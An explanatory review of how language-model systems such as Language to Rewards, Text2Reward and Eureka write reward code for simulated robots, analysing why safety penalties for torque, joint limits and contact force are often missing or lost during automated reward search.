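# Missing safety penalties in robot reward code written by language models

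## How language models write reward code for robots

Many robots learn to walk, balance or grasp by reinforcement learning. A computer program tries actions, usually in a physics simulator, receives a numerical score at each moment, and adjusts itself to increase the total score. The code that computes the score is the reward function. Training produces a policy, a controller that maps what the robot senses to commands for its motors. Writing a good reward function by hand is slow. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% called the results suboptimal. Since 2023, several research groups have used large language models to write reward functions, because the models can turn a one-sentence task description into working code.

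Suppose an engineer instructs a humanoid robot to "run forward." The engineer also expects that its knees will not slam against the end of their range, its motors will stay within the torque they can sustain, and its feet will not strike the floor hard enough to damage the ankles. The robot should also keep to a moderate speed, avoid motor commands that jump back and forth, and not knock over a chair on the way. A requirement that the user takes for granted and does not state is an implicit constraint, and it does not affect training unless the reward, the simulator or the controller represents it. If the reward counts only distance covered, a policy that gains a little speed by driving the robot's knees into their stops will outscore a gentler one.

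A reward function is usually a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, in which each reward term r measures one aspect of behavior and its weight w sets how much that aspect counts. A safety term is a reward term that discourages harmful or damaging motion, whatever its effect on task success. The common types are these:

| Safety term | What it discourages | What the code typically measures |
|---|---|---|
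| Joint limit | Joints at or near the end of their range | Joint angles compared with the upper and lower limits |
| Effort | High motor torque or energy use | Sum of squared torques or squared commands |
| Contact force | Hard impacts of feet, hands or body | Force-sensor readings above a threshold |
| Speed | Fast joints, gripper or body | Speed above a threshold |
| Action rate | Jumps between consecutive motor commands | Squared difference between the current and the previous command |
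| Posture | Tipping over and falling | Torso height and tilt |
| Collateral disturbance | Unneeded changes to objects or surroundings | Movement of objects that the task does not mention |

Some reward terms serve both the task and safety. A posture term, for example, helps keep a running robot upright, which protects the machine and lets it continue running. A torque penalty with a tiny weight barely changes the robot's behavior, while a robot with no penalty at all can still move gently if its controller caps every command. It is therefore necessary to ask separately whether the code contains a safety term, whether that term has an effective shape and weight, and whether the trained robot moves safely, because evidence on one of these questions is weak evidence on the others.

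### Language to Rewards

The design that leaves the language model least freedom comes from Google DeepMind. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, start by having GPT-4 fill in a template that describes the desired motion in ordinary English. For a four-legged robot the template has slots for torso height, pitch and roll, for heading or turning speed, for destination or walking speed, and optional lines about each foot. A second prompt then has the model translate this description into calls to functions that people wrote beforehand, such as one that sets the target height and speed of the torso. The calls fill in the numbers of a reward with this form:

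R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a is the action. Each rᵢ is a residual, the gap between some quantity and its target ψᵢ. If the torso should be 0.3 meters high, the residual is the actual height minus 0.3. The function nᵢ turns the residual into a nonnegative cost.

In the last step, a planner called MuJoCo MPC uses a physics simulation to find a short sequence of actions that maximizes the reward. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new state. This step involves no training, so strictly speaking Language to Rewards doesn't produce a policy. Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a dexterous hand. It reliably handled 90% of them, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model wrote programs using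 ready-made skills.

In one of their comparisons, the model wrote the reward calls directly, without the English description. Its code for opening a drawer often gave a reward for the drawer being open but left out the term that brings the hand to the handle. A model that can omit a term the task requires can certainly omit a safety penalty, since the robot can still complete the task without one, though roughly.

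In this design, the model has almost no way to add its own safety term. Yu and colleagues instruct it not to invent functions or add descriptions outside the template, and to write as few lines as possible. The model can set a cautious value, such as a lower walking speed, but it cannot write a penalty that the interface lacks. In the prompt for the four-legged robot, they also tell the model to assume "a good low-level controller that maintains balance and stability", and in both template prompts they state that the robot can do anything. Whoever wrote the interface and the controller is therefore responsible for protecting the hardware.

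The appendix lists the residuals those people supplied. The four-legged robot has eleven, covering the position, height, orientation and speed of the torso and the position of the feet. The arm and hand have five, covering the distance between objects, the position, height and orientation of an object, and the setting of a joint on the drawer or faucet. Neither list has a term for the robot's own joint limits, motor torque or contact force. The physical models of simulated robots commonly include joint ranges and motor limits, which keep a simulated knee from bending past its stop, but no term in the reward discourages the robot from pushing against the stop.

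Yu and colleagues addressed part of this gap when they moved to a real arm. The planner had found maneuvers too dynamic for existing hardware, so they wrote an extra regularizer, a term that keeps motion calm whatever the task is. It penalizes gripper speed above 0.3, with a weight of 3, and joint speed above 0.7, with a weight of 1. Smaller parts of the term penalize fast-moving objects (weight 0.05) and a mismatch between gripper and object speeds (0.1), and a final part makes the gripper open and close at the right moments. People designed these soft speed limits for one robot after seeing what the planner did without them. The regularizer still has no term for torque or contact force.

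### Text2Reward

*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the fixed menu. Its model writes ordinary Python, with conditions, stages and calls to numerical libraries, so in principle it can write any penalty that code can express. The model needs a description of the available quantities, so an expert first represents the environment as a compact set of Python classes: a robot with a gripper position, joint positions and joint velocities, and objects with their own positions and velocities. The prompt combines this description with some hints and an instruction such as "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters." In one variant, the prompt also includes a worked example retrieved from a library of earlier instructions and their reward code.

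The system then runs the code and returns any error message to the model, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the resulting reward code to train a policy. If a person watches a video of the trained robot and comments on it, the model can revise the reward and training restarts. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as or better than expert-written ones in success rate and speed of learning. Six walking, flipping and posing behaviors reached success rates of 94% or more, as judged by the researchers from video.

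When a language model includes a safety term in its reward code, the prompt may have suggested it. In their prompt, Xie and colleagues list the usual parts of a manipulation reward: the distance from the gripper to the object, the distance from the object to its goal, "regularization of the robot's action", and optional extra constraints on the object and the robot. The model's published code for lifting a cube follows this list. Its last line subtracts 0.01 times the size of the action, with a comment that the robot should not take very big actions.

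The effect of an action penalty depends on what an action is. In ManiSkill2, the simulated benchmark that contains the cube task, an action is a small change in the gripper's position and orientation, so the penalty mostly slows the gripper down. In the walking tasks, an action is a set of joint torques, so the same line would discourage large torques. Neither version penalizes a collision with the table.

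The class description also limits which penalties a model can write. The published example includes joint positions and velocities but not joint limits, torques or contact forces. A model might recall a common arm's joint limits from its training data and hard-code them, but it cannot penalize contact force without a variable that measures it. Some protection comes from outside the reward. The environment restricts each component of an action to the range from −1 to 1, which caps how far the gripper can move in one step. A cap like this is a hard constraint, a limit that the training method or the controller enforces no matter how much reward the robot earns elsewhere.

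Xie and colleagues recognized that users' instructions can be incomplete. In their example, a user tells a robot to open a cabinet without saying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. Both open the cabinet, but pulling the handle is less likely to damage the furniture and the robot. They rely on the user to watch a video of the robot and tell the system to use the handle, which works when someone is watching and the damage is visible.

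### Eureka

With Eureka, Ma and colleagues removed the expert's class description and the hints about what a reward should contain, and they added an automatic search. The inputs are a task sentence and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations, which a script extracts. The search then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, independently of one another.
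2. The system trains a policy on each one that runs without errors.
3. It scores every trained policy with a fitness function, a separate measure of task performance that comes with the benchmark, and keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest.
4. It compiles a reward reflection, a text summary of how each reward term and the fitness score changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward function with its reflection and writes 16 revisions.

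The system tries 80 reward functions over five rounds, and Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search five times for each task. The separate fitness score is necessary because totals from two reward functions are not comparable. Doubling the weights, for example, doubles every total without making the robot behave any better.

Ma and colleagues define the problem formally, adapting an older definition by Singh, Lewis and Barto. Let M be the world, which consists of its states, its actions and the rules by which one state leads to the next. Let A_M(R) be the policy that a learning algorithm produces in that world from the reward function R, and let F give any policy a fitness score. The problem is to find the R that maximizes F(A_M(R)). Safety affects the choice of R only through its effect on F, and for the benchmark's running humanoid, F is forward progress.

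A published exchange about that humanoid shows how the reflection works. The second-round reward had two terms, one for forward speed and one for torso height. During training, the speed term climbed from about 1 to more than 200, while the height term stayed between 3.02 and 3.33. The prompt includes advice to rescale, rewrite or discard a term that hardly changes, and to rescale one that is far larger than the rest. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty on large actions to save energy, and the best fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues cut the reflection down to the fitness score alone, the average result on the nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator fell by 28.6%. But the reflection covers only terms that the code already contains, so if no term measures contact force, it won't show that the feet are hitting the floor too hard.

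Eureka's prompts ask for a reward that helps the robot learn the task and do not mention safety, so a safety term has to come mostly from the model. The code the model receives often includes the variables needed for such a term. For the humanoid, the code given to GPT-4 includes the upper and lower joint limits, the forces at the joints and force sensor readings, so the model could write the penalties in several rows of the table above without any new variables.

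The penalties in a model's reward code sometimes seem to come from people's earlier work. In a separate humanoid experiment, where written human comments replaced the automatic reflection, the first reward penalized energy use and joints at their limits. Its list of arguments already contained `energy_cost_scale` and `joints_at_limit_cost_scale`, names that human designers had given to their own penalties, so it is hard to tell how much the penalties originated with the model.

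Ma and colleagues remove the human-written reward, including any default penalties, from the environment code before the model receives it, so the model cannot copy those penalties. The human-written rewards did not always apply their penalties either. The expert reward for pushing blocks with two hands calculates a penalty on large actions but never adds it to the total.

Eureka made the approach famous in 2023, when its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered 10 kinds of robot. The average normalized improvement was 52%. The task score used for the nine Isaac Gym tasks is a method's improvement over a policy trained directly on the fitness function, divided by the human reward's improvement over that policy. For the 20 two-handed tasks, it is the success rate. Two humanoids that cover the same distance therefore score the same, even if one moves in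 a way that would damage its joints. Apart from a preliminary hopping experiment on a real robot, all of this took place in simulation, where nothing wears out or breaks.

### Successors

*Weights or Skills?* (2026) groups the three systems in a family where the language model programs the reward or the training environment, and an optimizer turns it into behavior. An early extension, DrEureka, also automated domain randomization (*Act-Observe-Rewrite*, 2026), which varies the simulated physics so that a policy carries over to a real robot. Most newer systems keep Eureka's loop of writing a reward, training on it and revising it, but replace one part of the loop.

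Several later methods replace the feedback used in Text2Reward and Eureka. In Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts*, the language model first lays the task out as a graph of subgoals. After training, a second model that can process video examines recordings of the robot and suggests changes, which a person did in Text2Reward. *RDA* (2026) similarly uses visual analysis of the robot's movements, where Eureka uses only the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward term. Video could in principle reveal a violent motion that no reward term records and that Eureka's statistics would therefore miss, but this depends on what the second model looks for. Yao and colleagues direct theirs to look for task completion, failure modes and room for improvement, and they judge the outcome by success rate and episode length.

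Training a policy for every candidate takes a lot of computation, which other successors try to reduce. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CARD, which uses recorded trajectories to refine reward code without retraining in each round, and PROF, which applies preference optimization in offline settings, where learning uses existing data. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree and explores the promising branches further, whereas Eureka carries forward only the best candidate. *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules from rewards it has already generated. These changes mainly affect how quickly a search finds a high-scoring reward.

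*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) focuses on the weights of the reward terms. Its system, tested on Eureka's 29 tasks, reuses similar reward terms and then tunes each one by Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past trials to pick the next setting. This tuning could help when a safety term is too weak, but it can't add a missing term. The instruction in Mo's worked example avoids that problem by telling a four-legged robot to walk at 1.0 meter per second without toppling and with as few unnecessary jerks as possible, constraints that few users would think to state.

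In the most recent work, the language model also evaluates the reward code. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) compares its system, RoboForge, with a baseline that uses a Eureka-style search with two rounds of two candidates each. In this baseline, the agent builds the task environment and the evaluator before it writes any reward, and it compares the candidates itself instead of applying a fixed selection rule. Eureka took its fitness function from the people who built the benchmark. When one agent writes both the reward and the test, a constraint that the user never mentioned can be missing from both, and a high score won't reveal the omission.

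## Why automatic reward search can drop safety penalties

A finished reward function may lack a safety penalty because the language model never wrote one. Sometimes the model could not have written it, because no available variable measures the harm. In an automatic search, a penalty that the model did write can also be lost, either because the search rejects the candidate that contains it or because the model deletes it while revising the code. These causes need different remedies. For example, asking for safety in the prompt does little good if the search then rejects the candidates that comply.

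### Selection by task score

Eureka chooses between reward functions by fitness alone, so safety affects the choice only if the fitness function measures it. Ma and colleagues list a short fitness function for each of their 29 tasks. For the running humanoid, it is the current distance minus the previous one. In FrankaCabinet, where a robot arm opens a cabinet, it is 1 if the drawer is open past 0.39 and 0 otherwise. A quadcopter's fitness falls as it gets farther from its target, and two robot hands pouring from a kettle succeed if the spout comes within 0.05 of the bucket. None of the 29 functions penalizes motor torque, hard impacts or joints at their limits.

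Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch for the humanoid includes these two candidates:

- Reward A counts only forward speed. Its policy runs at 6.0 meters per second and drives a knee into its stop 40 times a minute.
- Reward B counts forward speed and subtracts a penalty for joints near their limits. Its policy runs at 5.6 meters per second and hits a stop twice a minute.

Eureka compares only the speeds, 6.0 and 5.6 meters per second, and keeps A. Suppose the user would give up c meters per second to avoid one impact per minute. B is then better whenever 5.6 − 2c is greater than 6.0 − 40c, which is when c is above about 0.011. Almost any owner of an expensive robot would give up that much speed to avoid an impact per minute, but the fitness function has c equal to zero.

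The loss also carries over to later rounds. Eureka trims the conversation so that the next prompt contains only the last winning reward function and its reflection. B's penalty is no longer in the prompt, so the model would have to generate it again. *R²E*, a reward search published in October 2026, still carries the best performers forward, in a shared pool. It lists how to retain what failed reward functions contain as an open question. One of its model roles is called the Guardian, but that role is meant to keep training stable, not to protect the robot.

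In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that the search in their own earlier system favors reward functions without safety terms, such as a torque penalty, because a policy can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally. They respond by asking for safety in the prompt but keep the same selection rule, and the new success criteria still contain no safety cost. For example, when a four-legged robot is told to run at 2 meters per second, its score at each step is exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is forward speed.

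In one of their comparisons, which gives a rough test, the search produced a policy that averaged 1.83 meters per second in simulation when the prompt had no safety wording, and 1.70 when it did. The formula turns these speeds into scores of about 0.89 and 0.70, so if both reward functions had been in one batch, the search would have kept the one written without safety wording, whose policy failed on the real robot. This supports the argument that a policy can score higher on the task and be less safe. It doesn't show that selection removes every penalty, because the faster policy's reward function still penalized action rate and body rotation.

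How strongly selection disfavors a penalty depends on the fitness function. A distance score has no maximum, so any speed lost to the penalty lowers it. The cabinet score cannot exceed 1, and a gentle pull that opens the drawer scores the same as a violent one. If the gentle and violent policies both always succeed, they tie, and the choice between them does not depend on safety. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports a near tie between two methods for teaching a humanoid to stand up. Their success rates were similar, but the method that ignored torque and control limits did much worse on smoothness and safety. Eureka also trains only one policy per candidate during the search, so luck can decide between close scores.

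The obvious fix is to include safety in the selection rule. *EvoNav* (2026), a reward search for robots moving through crowds, assesses how each candidate affects success, safety and efficiency. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) replaces the fitness function with a vision-language model that compares the trained policies and picks the best, so safety affects the choice only if the model's comparisons account for it. The same paper notes that a fitness function isn't necessarily easier to design than a reward function. Someone who could list every safety penalty for the fitness function could have put them directly in the reward function.

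### When unsafe motion lowers the score

Selection can also preserve a penalty. In the invented example, suppose that A's violent gait makes the humanoid fall in a third of its runs, on average halfway through. If a fallen robot covers no more ground and the score averages over the full run, A's fitness drops to 6.0 × 5/6 = 5.0. B's fitness of 5.6 is now higher, so the search keeps the joint-limit penalty because it helps the robot run.

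In two of Eureka's published exchanges, the score rose in the round that added a penalty. One is the humanoid revision, which added an energy penalty. In the other, a dexterous hand turns an object to a target orientation. The first reward measured only orientation and reached a score of 9.29. GPT-4 then added a penalty on fast rotation of the object, to make the spinning more stable, and the score rose to 10.43.

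Neither case isolates the penalty's effect. The humanoid revision also rescaled two other terms, and the rotation penalty has an odd formula that makes it shrink as the object spins faster. Still, both cases show that a search whose fitness function has no safety term can select code with added penalties. It should select them mainly for harms that interrupt the task during a simulated run, such as falling over or dropping the object, because a harm such as a motor overheating after a month of use does not lower the score.

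### Deleting a penalty during revision

In Eureka's prompt, Ma and colleagues advise rescaling, rewriting or discarding a term whose values hardly change, because they take such values to mean that "RL is not able to optimize this component as it is written."

That diagnosis suits a task reward that never rises, but it can be wrong for a penalty. Suppose a joint-limit penalty stays at zero from the early checkpoints to the end of training. The robot might never have approached its limits even without the penalty, or the penalty may be what keeps it away from them. The statistics look the same in both cases, but if the penalty was working and is deleted, the next policy could drive the joints into their stops. Even a penalty that is unnecessary now may become necessary if a later revision gives more weight to speed.

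Training once without the penalty and counting how often the robot violates its limits would distinguish the two cases. When the model discards a term, Eureka trains without it but does not count these violations.

Other instructions in the prompt could have a similar effect. If success stays near zero, the model must rewrite the entire reward function, including the penalties. It must also rescale any unusually large term, which could weaken a penalty that someone made large on purpose.

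The published exchanges only partly support this mechanism. GPT-4 discarded one humanoid term because all its values were zero, but that term was a tracking reward, not a penalty. The humanoid's height term comes closer. Its values hardly changed and correspond to a torso about 1.1 to 1.2 meters above the ground, as expected for an upright robot. GPT-4 concluded that the term had little impact on learning but kept it. GPT-4 also shrank the height term far less than the speed term, so height counted for more at running speed than before.

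A penalty did disappear in the experiment where a person's comments replaced the automatic statistics. GPT-4 had added a penalty for a low torso to stop the humanoid from waddling like a duck. In the next version, while fixing a hopping gait, it left that penalty out, and the person had to ask for it back. No statistic prompted the deletion, but GPT-4 rewrites the whole function each time and can fail to copy a line. The penalties on energy use and joint limits remained in all five versions.

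The same kind of feedback can also strengthen a penalty. When Ma and colleagues used DrEureka to train a robot to balance on a ball, the language model received feedback on how the smoothness penalty had changed during training and raised its weight from 0.1 to 0.5. The task prompt already included an instruction to penalize jittery actions that might burn out the motors. None of these exchanges shows a model deleting a torque or joint-limit penalty because its values were flat. The prompt's wording implies that such deletions can happen, but their frequency is unknown.

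### Harms that the code cannot measure

Eureka's formatting instructions allow only variables that already belong to the environment and forbid new inputs. If the extracted observation code omits contact forces, the model cannot penalize them directly without breaking this rule, even if the simulator calculates them elsewhere.

Even when no variable measures contact force, the search may still find a substitute for penalizing it. Slower movement usually means softer impacts, so a penalty on speed can reduce contact forces. But this discourages all fast motion, including motion that touches nothing.

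A variable can also be available but hard to use. Ma and colleagues tested a second humanoid environment in which the observation is a single array of 376 numbers, 84 of which are the external forces on the body. The model can penalize those forces only if it works out which positions in the array hold them. A named force-sensor variable makes the same penalty much easier to write.

The simulation may include an object near the robot, such as a vase, that is missing from the variables available to the reward code. The robot can then knock it over during training without a penalty. Perhaps more often, the simulation has no vase at all. The policy then gets no practice at avoiding one, and adding a collision penalty to the reward code would not help until someone also added the vase.

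### Negative side effects and the meaning of a missing term

The vase example comes from older research on negative side effects, the unintended disturbances a robot causes while doing its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage walls or short out electrical sockets, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible.

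In a weighted sum, leaving out a variable is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The reward is then the same whether a vase is broken or intact, so the robot has an incentive to break it if that saves even a fraction of a second. Amodei and colleagues describe this as implicit indifference. They suggest the designer meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment."

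*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result for a simplified world with limited resources, where the reward covers only some of the attributes a person cares about. Under certain conditions, optimizing such a reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The result does not apply literally to a robot, which has physical limits. But it gives a reason to expect that a more thorough search could make the neglected attributes worse if the robot's motors must trade gentleness for speed.

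One response is to penalize changes to the environment in general, so that the designer doesn't have to name each object. It is hard, however, to choose what to compare the environment with. Penalizing any difference from the starting state gives the robot a reason to resist changes that people make. Comparing with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that the robot may then achieve its goal and undo the result. A robot rewarded for opening a drawer, for example, could collect the reward and then shut the drawer again.

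*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. In its experiments, using one randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects. *Be Considerate* (2021) objects to methods that consider only the agent's own future abilities, since an action that doesn't reduce those abilities may still harm someone else. All these penalties depend on the variables that describe the world. If the state doesn't include a vase, a measure of change in the state won't detect that the vase broke.

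A different response is to stop taking the missing term literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, a designer tests a robot's reward on maps with grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses in the training world M̃ when it follows the written weights w̃. The probability that the designer's true weights are w is then

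P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief about the weights before it sees the written reward, β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z̃(w) adjusts for the other rewards the designer could have written. The training maps have no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever the designer writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both exp(β wᵀφ̃) and Z̃(w), and the written reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. The robot samples several plausible sets of weights and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across them.

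On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It avoided lava even when its observations had no label for lava, though results were weaker when the designer had based the reward on a terrain classifier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot also avoids good things that are unfamiliar, such as a pot of gold.

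This reasoning fits well for a vase that was never in the simulator, because the missing penalty is no evidence of whether the user minds a broken vase. Joint limits are a harder case because the simulator includes them, and a policy may hit them throughout training. Inverse reward design assumes that a written reward tends to produce the behavior the designer wants in the training world, so it would treat the missing penalty as some evidence that these impacts are acceptable. Eureka undermines that assumption because it chose the reward using a fitness function that didn't penalize impacts.

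### What to look for in published code

If selection removes penalties, they should be rarer in winning reward functions than in the full set of candidates, especially when fitness measures speed or distance. The surviving penalties should mostly be ones that help the task, such as those that keep a robot upright. Checking this requires seeing the rejected candidates. One published Eureka reward for FrankaCabinet has terms for bringing the gripper and fingers to the handle and for opening the drawer, but no safety term. This is equally consistent with selection removing a penalty and with the model never writing one.

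If penalties are deleted during revision, consecutive versions of the code should show a penalty disappearing just after a report that its values were flat. If the cause is a lack of variables, penalties should appear more often where joint limits and forces have clear names, and should never cover objects that the environment omits. A lack of variables cannot explain why the humanoid reward with the energy penalty has no penalty for joint limits or contact forces, because GPT-4 had variables for both.

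## Safety terms in reward code written without a safety request

Unitree's Go1 is a small four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. In DrEureka, Ma and colleagues compare two reward functions that train the robot to run forward at 2 meters per second. Robotics researchers wrote one by hand and had already tested their training code on a real robot. GPT-4 wrote the other from a prompt with no safety wording.

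### The Go1 reward and its human-written counterpart

GPT-4's prompt contained the environment's source code and a request for a reward that makes the Go1 run forward at exactly 2.0 meters per second. GPT-4 also received a general instruction to write reward functions that solve the task as effectively as possible. Neither the prompt nor the instruction indicated that the policy would later run on a real robot.

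The table compares the two reward functions. In the formulas, v is velocity, ω is the torso's angular velocity, and a is the command sent to the joints.

| What the term measures | Human-written reward | GPT-4's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.02 · exp(−(v − target)²/0.25) | exp(−(v − target)²/2) |
| Turning speed | 0.01 · exp(−(ω − target)²/0.25) | No target |
| Time each foot spends in the air | 0.02 · seconds, paid at landing | None |
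| Vertical velocity | −0.04 · v² | None |
| Roll and pitch velocity | −0.001 · ω² | −0.25 · ‖ω‖, which also includes turning |
| Torso height | −0.6 · (height − target)² | None |
| Torso orientation | −0.1 · tilt² | None |
| Collision | −0.02 whenever one occurs | None |
| Joint limit | −0.2 · distance past the limit | None |
| Torque | −0.000002 · torque² | None |
| Joint acceleration | −0.000000005 · acceleration² | None |
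| Action rate | −0.0002 · (change in a)² | −0.25 · ‖change in a‖ |

Nine of the 12 human-written terms are penalties, and GPT-4's reward has counterparts for only two of them. The robot therefore loses no reward for running in a crouch, hitting something with its body or pushing a joint past its limit, as long as it keeps its speed and moves smoothly.

The missing torque penalty has a tiny weight, but it can be large relative to the reward for forward speed. If each of the 12 joints exerts 10 newton-meters, the squared torques add up to 1,200 and the human-written penalty is 0.0024, which is 12% of the maximum forward-speed reward. At 20 newton-meters per joint, the penalty is 48% of that maximum.

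GPT-4's action-rate penalty is stronger than the human-written one. When the command changes by 1 unit, GPT-4's penalty subtracts a quarter of the maximum speed reward, while the human-written one subtracts 1%. GPT-4 may have included this penalty because the environment code stores the previous command in a variable called `last_actions`, which has few obvious uses other than penalizing sudden changes in the command.

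A lack of variables explains at most three of the seven omissions, because GPT-4 could have written the other four penalties with variables already in the environment code. When Ma and colleagues added safety wording to the prompt, GPT-4 used those variables to write terms for torso height, orientation and joint limits. The array that supplied the height also holds the vertical velocity, which the fourth penalty needs.

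The comparison is still somewhat unfair to GPT-4. The human designers knew that their policy had to work on hardware, but nobody told the model. An engineer who wanted only a simulated robot that runs at 2 meters per second might write a similarly short reward. The penalties could be missing because GPT-4 lacked context, knowledge or both, and the code alone isn't enough to tell which.

The human-written reward is also an imperfect standard. Its designers trained the robot with a curriculum that gradually raises the target speed. When Ma and colleagues instead fixed the target at 2 meters per second, training with this reward made little progress in simulation, probably in part because its speed term is narrow. A robot that stands still receives exp(−16) from that term, about one ten-millionth of the maximum, so it gets almost no signal that moving would help. The nine penalties apply from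 the start of training, so standing still in a good posture can look like the best option. GPT-4's formula gives the same robot exp(−2), or about 14% of the maximum. A search that judges rewards by simulated performance could select GPT-4's version for this reason alone.

GPT-4's reward is also a single sample. Ma and colleagues published only the winning reward from the search, so the penalties in the other candidates are unknown.

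### Eureka's cabinet, humanoid and two-handed tasks

None of Eureka's 29 task descriptions includes a requirement for low effort, gentle contact or distance from the joint limits. In two of them, the goal is for a simulated robot to run as fast as possible. Leaving speed uncapped in those two tasks arguably follows the user's request, but that doesn't mean the user accepts damage to the joints.

The reward that Ma and colleagues published for FrankaCabinet has no penalty to balance its three task terms. Let d be the distance from the gripper to the handle, l and r the distances from its two fingers to the handle, and x how far the drawer is open. The reward is

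R = 1/(1 + 20d) + exp(−20(l + r)) + exp(20x)

The first two terms never exceed 1. The third reaches about 2,440 at the success threshold of x = 0.39, so nearly all of the reward comes from having the drawer open. Opening the drawer sooner increases the total reward, and no term penalizes a violent pull.

The benchmark measures how much a policy improves on one trained directly on the fitness function. The policy trained with this reward improved about 12 times as much as the policy trained with the human-written reward. But Ma and colleagues chose it to illustrate rewards that are negatively correlated with human-written ones, so it may not be typical of Eureka's output.

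GPT-4 sometimes adds a penalty without being asked. It gave the humanoid an energy penalty even though neither the task description nor the training statistics had mentioned energy. The joint-limit penalty in the separate run with human comments may instead have come from the function's arguments, which already included a named cost for it. In the automatic run, the code supplied the joint limits but no named cost, and the published versions have no joint-limit penalty. This difference is consistent with a variable's name prompting the model to write the corresponding penalty, but with one run of each kind, it could easily be chance.

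People sometimes remove these penalties before the language model starts. To compare Eureka with Language to Rewards, Ma and colleagues wrote new menus of reward functions for Language to Rewards, based where possible on parts of the human-written rewards. The humanoid menu has three entries: torso height, torso speed and the angle to the target. It has no penalties for energy use or joint limits, although the human designers had defined scales for both. The menus for the other robots don't penalize effort, joint limits or contact force either. Any reward that a model assembles from these menus will therefore lack such penalties.

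Ma and colleagues also tried starting Eureka from a human-written reward instead of from scratch. They published two examples, one of two hands pouring from a kettle and one of two hands throwing and catching an object. In both, GPT-4 kept every human-written term and changed only the weights and formulas. The success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.91 for the kettle task and from 0.33 to 0.64 for the catching task.

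Neither of these human-written rewards had a safety penalty, and GPT-4 didn't add one. If it treats penalties as it treated the other terms, starting from a human-written reward that already includes penalties could be a simple way to keep them. But the two examples cover only the first revision, and the model could still drop a penalty in a later one.

### Text2Reward's manipulation and movement tasks

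Xie and colleagues published reward code for six manipulation tasks: lifting a cube, moving a cube to a goal, turning a faucet, opening a cabinet door, opening a cabinet drawer and pushing a chair. Each task has three versions of the code. GPT-4 wrote one from the basic prompt and another from that prompt plus a worked example, and the benchmark's experts wrote the third.

All six versions from the basic prompt and five of the six written with a worked example compute a penalty on large actions, but only one of the six expert versions does. GPT-4 wrote this penalty more often than the experts did, but its prompt had suggested it, so these counts are weak evidence of what the model would do without that hint.

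A worked example can preserve a penalty while making it far too weak to matter. In the chair task, the expert code subtracts 0.000001 times the size of the action. GPT-4's door and drawer rewards contain the same four lines, including the comments, so GPT-4 probably copied them from a retrieved example. In the versions from the basic prompt, the corresponding weight is 0.2, which is 200,000 times as large.

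An example without an action penalty may also lead the model to leave one out. The expert code for moving a cube has no such penalty, and neither does GPT-4's second version for lifting a cube, which uses the same bonuses and variable names. The expert code for lifting a cube has no action penalty either, but GPT-4 added one in its second version for moving a cube, which closely resembles that code. GPT-4 also added an action penalty for the faucet, with a comment about penalizing actions that could damage the robot. The faucet instruction doesn't mention damage, so GPT-4 can evidently connect large actions with harm to hardware.

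None of the 18 versions penalizes contact force or joint limits, and the class description has no variables for either. GPT-4 had access to joint velocities but used them only to check whether the robot had stopped moving at the end of a task, so no version penalizes fast joint movement during the task.

The cabinet door task is a clearer case of omission. Once the door has opened far enough, the expert reward penalizes its speed, which encourages the robot to bring it to rest. The version GPT-4 wrote when given a worked example leaves this stage out. Xie and colleagues report that the omission made the task easier to learn and that this version did better than the expert reward. Under the user's instruction, the task was finished once the door passed its target position, even if the door then swung into a wall or a person.

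When an instruction mentions a hazard, the reward code usually includes a term for it. The chair instruction included keeping the chair from falling over, and all three versions penalize tilt. The instruction for stacking one cube on another did not include keeping the lower cube in place. In the published reward for that task, the target position moves with the lower cube, so the robot can push that cube across the table without a direct penalty. Two rounds of human feedback addressed releasing the upper cube and finishing more reliably, but the reward still had no direct penalty for moving the lower cube.

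In the movement tasks, GPT-4's rewards for a one-legged robot's back flip and for a four-legged robot waving a leg don't penalize large torques. The back-flip reward does subtract 100 if the robot seems to touch the ground with anything but its foot. It also contains a `speed_penalty`, but this subtracts 50 when the robot is too slow.

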